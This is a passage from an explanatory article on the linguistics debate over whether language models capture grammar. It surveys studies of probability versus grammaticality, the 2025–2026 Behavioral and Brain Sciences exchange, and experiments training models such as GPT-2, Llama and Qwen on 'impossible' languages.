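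They find it counterintuitive that language models almost always produce grammatical sentences, yet give many ungrammatical sentences a higher probability than some grammatical ones. The framework allows both. If mistakes are rare, all the ungrammatical strings together get only a small share of the total probability, even though some of them are individually more probable than grammatical sentences about unusual things.

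### Cold tears and cold laptops

Evelina Leivada, a linguist in Barcelona, and her co-authors objected in 2024 that people can judge a sentence without comparing it to another. They argued that if probability revealed grammar, a probability threshold should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

No threshold on raw probability can separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. English has no longest sentence, so it has infinitely many grammatical ones, and their probabilities cannot add up to more than one. For any ungrammatical string with a probability above zero, infinitely many grammatical sentences are therefore less probable. This answers the demand for a threshold, but it doesn't explain how people judge a sentence without comparing it to a second one. The classifiers in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* come closer to what people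 do, because they judge single sentences from a model's internal states.

In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025), Leivada, Montero and colleagues then tested whether ungrammatical sentences stand out from other strange ones. They changed the last two words of each of 50 ordinary sentences in four ways.

| Ending of *John was craving a glass of …* | Type |
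|---|---|
| cold water | ordinary |
| cold beer | ordinary but less frequent |
| water cold | ungrammatical |
| cold tears | odd, though tears are drinkable |
| cold laptops | makes no sense, though it is grammatical |

Researchers changed the endings of sentences and measured how much less probable each change made the sentence in eight language models. Grammatical endings like *cold tears* lowered the probability about as much as ungrammatical ones, and grammatical endings like *cold laptops* lowered it more. The researchers compare inferring bad grammar from low probability to inferring that a dish has too much salt from a diner's look of disgust, which too much oregano could also cause.

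Hu and colleagues would expect this result, since craving a glass of cold laptops is a very improbable message. Both groups accept that a low probability does not prove a sentence ungrammatical. They disagree about experiments that compare sentences differing only in grammaticality. Hu and colleagues think these reveal a model's knowledge of grammar, while Leivada and colleagues think they cannot, because the probabilities also reflect knowledge of drinks and laptops. The 2025 test included just one kind of grammatical error, an adjective after its noun, so it provides little evidence about whether other errors are easier to detect.

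The linguist Roni Katzir raised a more basic objection in 2023, writing that the distinction between likelihood and grammaticality is "entirely foreign" to language models. He and Danny Fox repeated the point a year later in terms of correctness and likelihood. An English speaker can tell that *The moons emerge* is correct but unlikely, whereas a model gives the string a single probability that combines the two. Fox and Katzir grant that probability is sometimes close enough to grammaticality to be informative. Minimal pairs do not fully answer their objection, because it is the researcher who separates grammar from message by choosing the sentences.

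Portelance and Jasbi (2025), in *On the Compatibility of Generative AI and Generative Linguistics*, reply that the objection assumes a model assigns probabilities only to strings. A model can also assign probabilities to the structures behind them. For example, *pancakes or bacon and eggs* has two structures. In one, pancakes are an alternative to bacon and eggs, and in the other, eggs come with either pancakes or bacon. A probabilistic grammar like Charniak's gives each structure its own probability. Experiments are needed to determine whether transformers do something similar internally.

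Hu and colleagues argue that asking a model directly whether a sentence is grammatical underestimates what it has learned. A model could know English perfectly and still be unable to answer if it had never encountered the word *grammatical*. One group of critics asked models to pretend that *glart* means both a group of aliens and the action of pleasing, and then asked whether *Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts* is grammatical. Two linguists who defend language models weren't sure of the answer, but Claude Opus 4.6 gave the one the critics had intended. It added that the answer could change if *glart* did not take its subject and object the way *please* does.

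### The "String Statistics Strawman"

Those two linguists, Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, published an article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2025 arguing that language models do not replace linguistic theories but can teach linguists about language. The journal invited commentaries, and 25 groups of researchers responded. Bolhuis and colleagues called the models "useless for linguistics", arguing that they are probabilistic and need vast amounts of data to analyse strings of words, while human language comes from a mental system that builds hierarchical structures.

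In their response of April 2026, Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, argue that critics like these treat neural models as if they were Markov models, the class that includes n-grams. They call this the String Statistics Strawman, and break it down as follows:

1. A language is a system of structures that generates grammatical sentences.
2. Language models, like Markov models, are statistical and learn from strings.
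3. Chomsky showed in 1957 that string statistics cannot describe such a system.
4. Therefore language models do not model language.

They accept that the models are probabilistic and learn from strings, but deny that the conclusion follows. A system that learns from strings can represent more than strings, just as children learn from sound and end up knowing more than sound patterns. Probabilistic models can also represent hierarchy, as the probabilistic grammars of the 1990s had shown. Neural models resemble n-gram models early in training but diverge from them later.

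Futrell and Mahowald also cite experiments. In 2018 McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent networks to turn statements into questions, and the networks learned a shortcut based on word order instead of sentence structure. In 2025 Ahuja and colleagues used the same training data with a more realistic training objective, and their models learned the structural rule. Other researchers have changed parts of a network's internal state and found that its output changes as if it represented hierarchical structure. Futrell and Mahowald concede that the structures a model finds can be wrong and do not always generalise as people's do. Their reply shows that nobody can rule out grammatical knowledge in these models on principle, but it leaves open how much any particular model has.

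*Language Models Model Language* (Borchmann, 2025) goes much further. It defines language as everything people say and write, and treats grammatical rules as its most frequent patterns. If this were right, grammaticality would not be a separate property that probabilities could fail to capture. The moon example is hard to fit into this view, since English speakers reject *The moon emerge* however often people produce it by mistake.

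### Generative linguists who see no conflict

Generative linguists, who work in Chomsky's tradition, do not all share Bolhuis's view. In *Not-So-Strange Love*, one of the commentaries, McCoy (2026) argues that a neural network can embody a generative theory. In an earlier project, he and his colleagues trained a network on many artificial languages whose syllables all obeyed one such theory. The trained network could then learn a new language's syllable patterns from 100 examples, while a standard network needed 20,000. It could also learn languages that the theory ruled out, but it needed far more examples. McCoy concludes that languages that are impossible under the theory are only improbable for the network.

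Chesi (2025), in *A Conclusive Remark on Linguistic Theorizing and Language Modeling*, argues that the success of large language models does not refute generative linguistics and even supports several of its ideas. He compares a trained model to an adult's grammar, and the untrained network to the capacity that lets a child acquire one. He concludes that linguists should study the network's design as well as its output. His group built a small network with a component modelled on Merge, the operation that joins two phrases in Chomsky's later theories. It barely reached the baseline on BLiMP, but for each kind of contrast it chose the same side, grammatical or ungrammatical, more than 80 percent of the time. An average score near 50 percent can hide this consistency.

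Futrell and Mahowald welcome McCoy's approach but do not count the success of language models as a win for generative linguistics. The models come from a rival tradition, which held that learners could pick up language from patterns of use without built-in rules. Futrell and Mahowald would consider it a striking victory for the generative side if researchers found that the models had arrived at generative structures by themselves.

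### Languages no human speaks

Generative linguists believe that people are born with a capacity to learn some kinds of language but not others. No known human language, for example, has a rule that depends on counting words. In a 2023 *New York Times* essay, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that programs like ChatGPT are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible."

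Kallini et al. (2024) tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* by rewriting an English corpus according to unnatural rules and training a new GPT-2 model, with about 100 million parameters, on each version. One rule put the words of each sentence in a random order. Another used one fixed scrambled order for all sentences of the same length, a third reversed every sentence, and a fourth moved the verb's ending four words to the right, as in *He clean his very messy bookshelf s*.

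English had the lowest perplexity in every comparison. Random order was the hardest to learn, followed by the fixed scrambles. Reversed English and the misplaced verb endings were only slightly harder than the English versions. The researchers suggest that GPT-2 learns languages more easily when words that help predict each other are close together, a property called information locality. Scrambling destroys this locality, while reversal keeps neighbouring words next to each other.

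Some of the differences were inevitable, because a ten-word sentence has about 3.6 million possible orders and no learner can predict which one a random shuffle will produce. Reversal and fixed scrambling can be undone, so a perfect predictor would predict those versions exactly as well as English. Only these reversible versions can therefore reveal a learner's preferences.

Tim Hunter pointed out a flaw in the test of verb endings. In the control language the ending comes directly after the verb, and in the unnatural one it comes four words later. GPT-2 might therefore have had trouble with the distance rather than the counting. A fair test would compare two distant endings, one placed by counting words and the other by sentence structure.

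Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, repeated the experiment with nine languages, including English, and six unnatural changes. GPT-2 learned the real language more easily in 28 of the 54 comparisons, which is about chance. It learned the real language more easily in eight of nine cases when the change swapped neighbouring words, but in only two of nine when the change reversed the whole sentence. Russian and Italian, in both their real and altered forms, were harder for GPT-2 than any version of the other seven languages.

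The three researchers prepared their text differently from Kallini and colleagues and used a different training schedule. They acknowledge that these differences could explain the disagreement, but argue that a good test should not depend on such choices. That argument also weakens their own result, which depends on the same kind of choices.

Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, also tried reversed English, with one training run per condition. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, tested it on GPT-2 and on Llama 3.2, another Meta model. The results for this one change to English do not agree:

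| Experiment | Reversed English compared with English |
|---|---|
| Kallini and colleagues, GPT-2 | slightly harder |
| Ziv and colleagues, GPT-2 | easier |
| Wang and Ma, GPT-2 | harder, with a loss up to 2.25 times as high |
| Jia and colleagues, GPT-2 | perplexity 1.1% higher |
| Jia and colleagues, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters | perplexity 0.5% lower |

Jia and colleagues mainly wanted to know what happens in larger models. The figures below show how much higher perplexity was than for unaltered English. Qwen 2.5 is a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

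| Change to English | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen 2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 84% | 92% | 34% | 39% |
| Fixed scramble | 58% | 37% | 22% | 17% |
| Verb marker four words later | 33% | 13% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Part of the sentence reversed | 10% | 7% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The gap is smaller in the larger models for every change except random order. Jia and colleagues attribute this exception to lost meaning, since a random shuffle makes it impossible to tell whether the earth revolves around the sun or the sun around the earth. They conclude that large models can master most unnatural languages, a result they consider closer to Chomsky's view than to that of Kallini and colleagues.

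Model size may not be the main reason. Llama and Qwen had already learned ordinary language before Jia and colleagues trained them further on the altered text, so they only had to learn how that text differed from English. Within the Qwen family, the gap for fixed scrambles stayed at about 22 percent from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and fell only at 14 billion. None of the experiments described here trained a model of that size from scratch on the altered languages, so they do not show whether a large untrained network would learn English more easily.

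Bowers and Mitchell (2025) are more critical in their commentary, *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*. They argue that models learn many unnatural languages about as easily as real ones, and that the ones that are hard to learn are just random or more complex. Futrell and Mahowald answer that every altered language in the 2024 study was harder than English, though for several the difference was small. They also deny that a model must fail at unnatural languages to be informative. They prefer the approach of Kallini and Potts (2025), who ask in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages* which built-in preferences would explain a model's pattern of successes and failures.

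People don't clearly pass the learning test either. In a 2003 brain-imaging study, Musso and colleagues taught volunteers real Italian rules and invented ones that no human language has. Futrell and Mahowald point out that the volunteers learned the invented rules about as accurately and as quickly as the real ones. Linguists who regard such rules as impossible rely instead on the study's finding that the two kinds of rule engaged different parts of the brain. Perplexity curves can't show a difference of that kind, because they measure only how quickly and how well a model learns.
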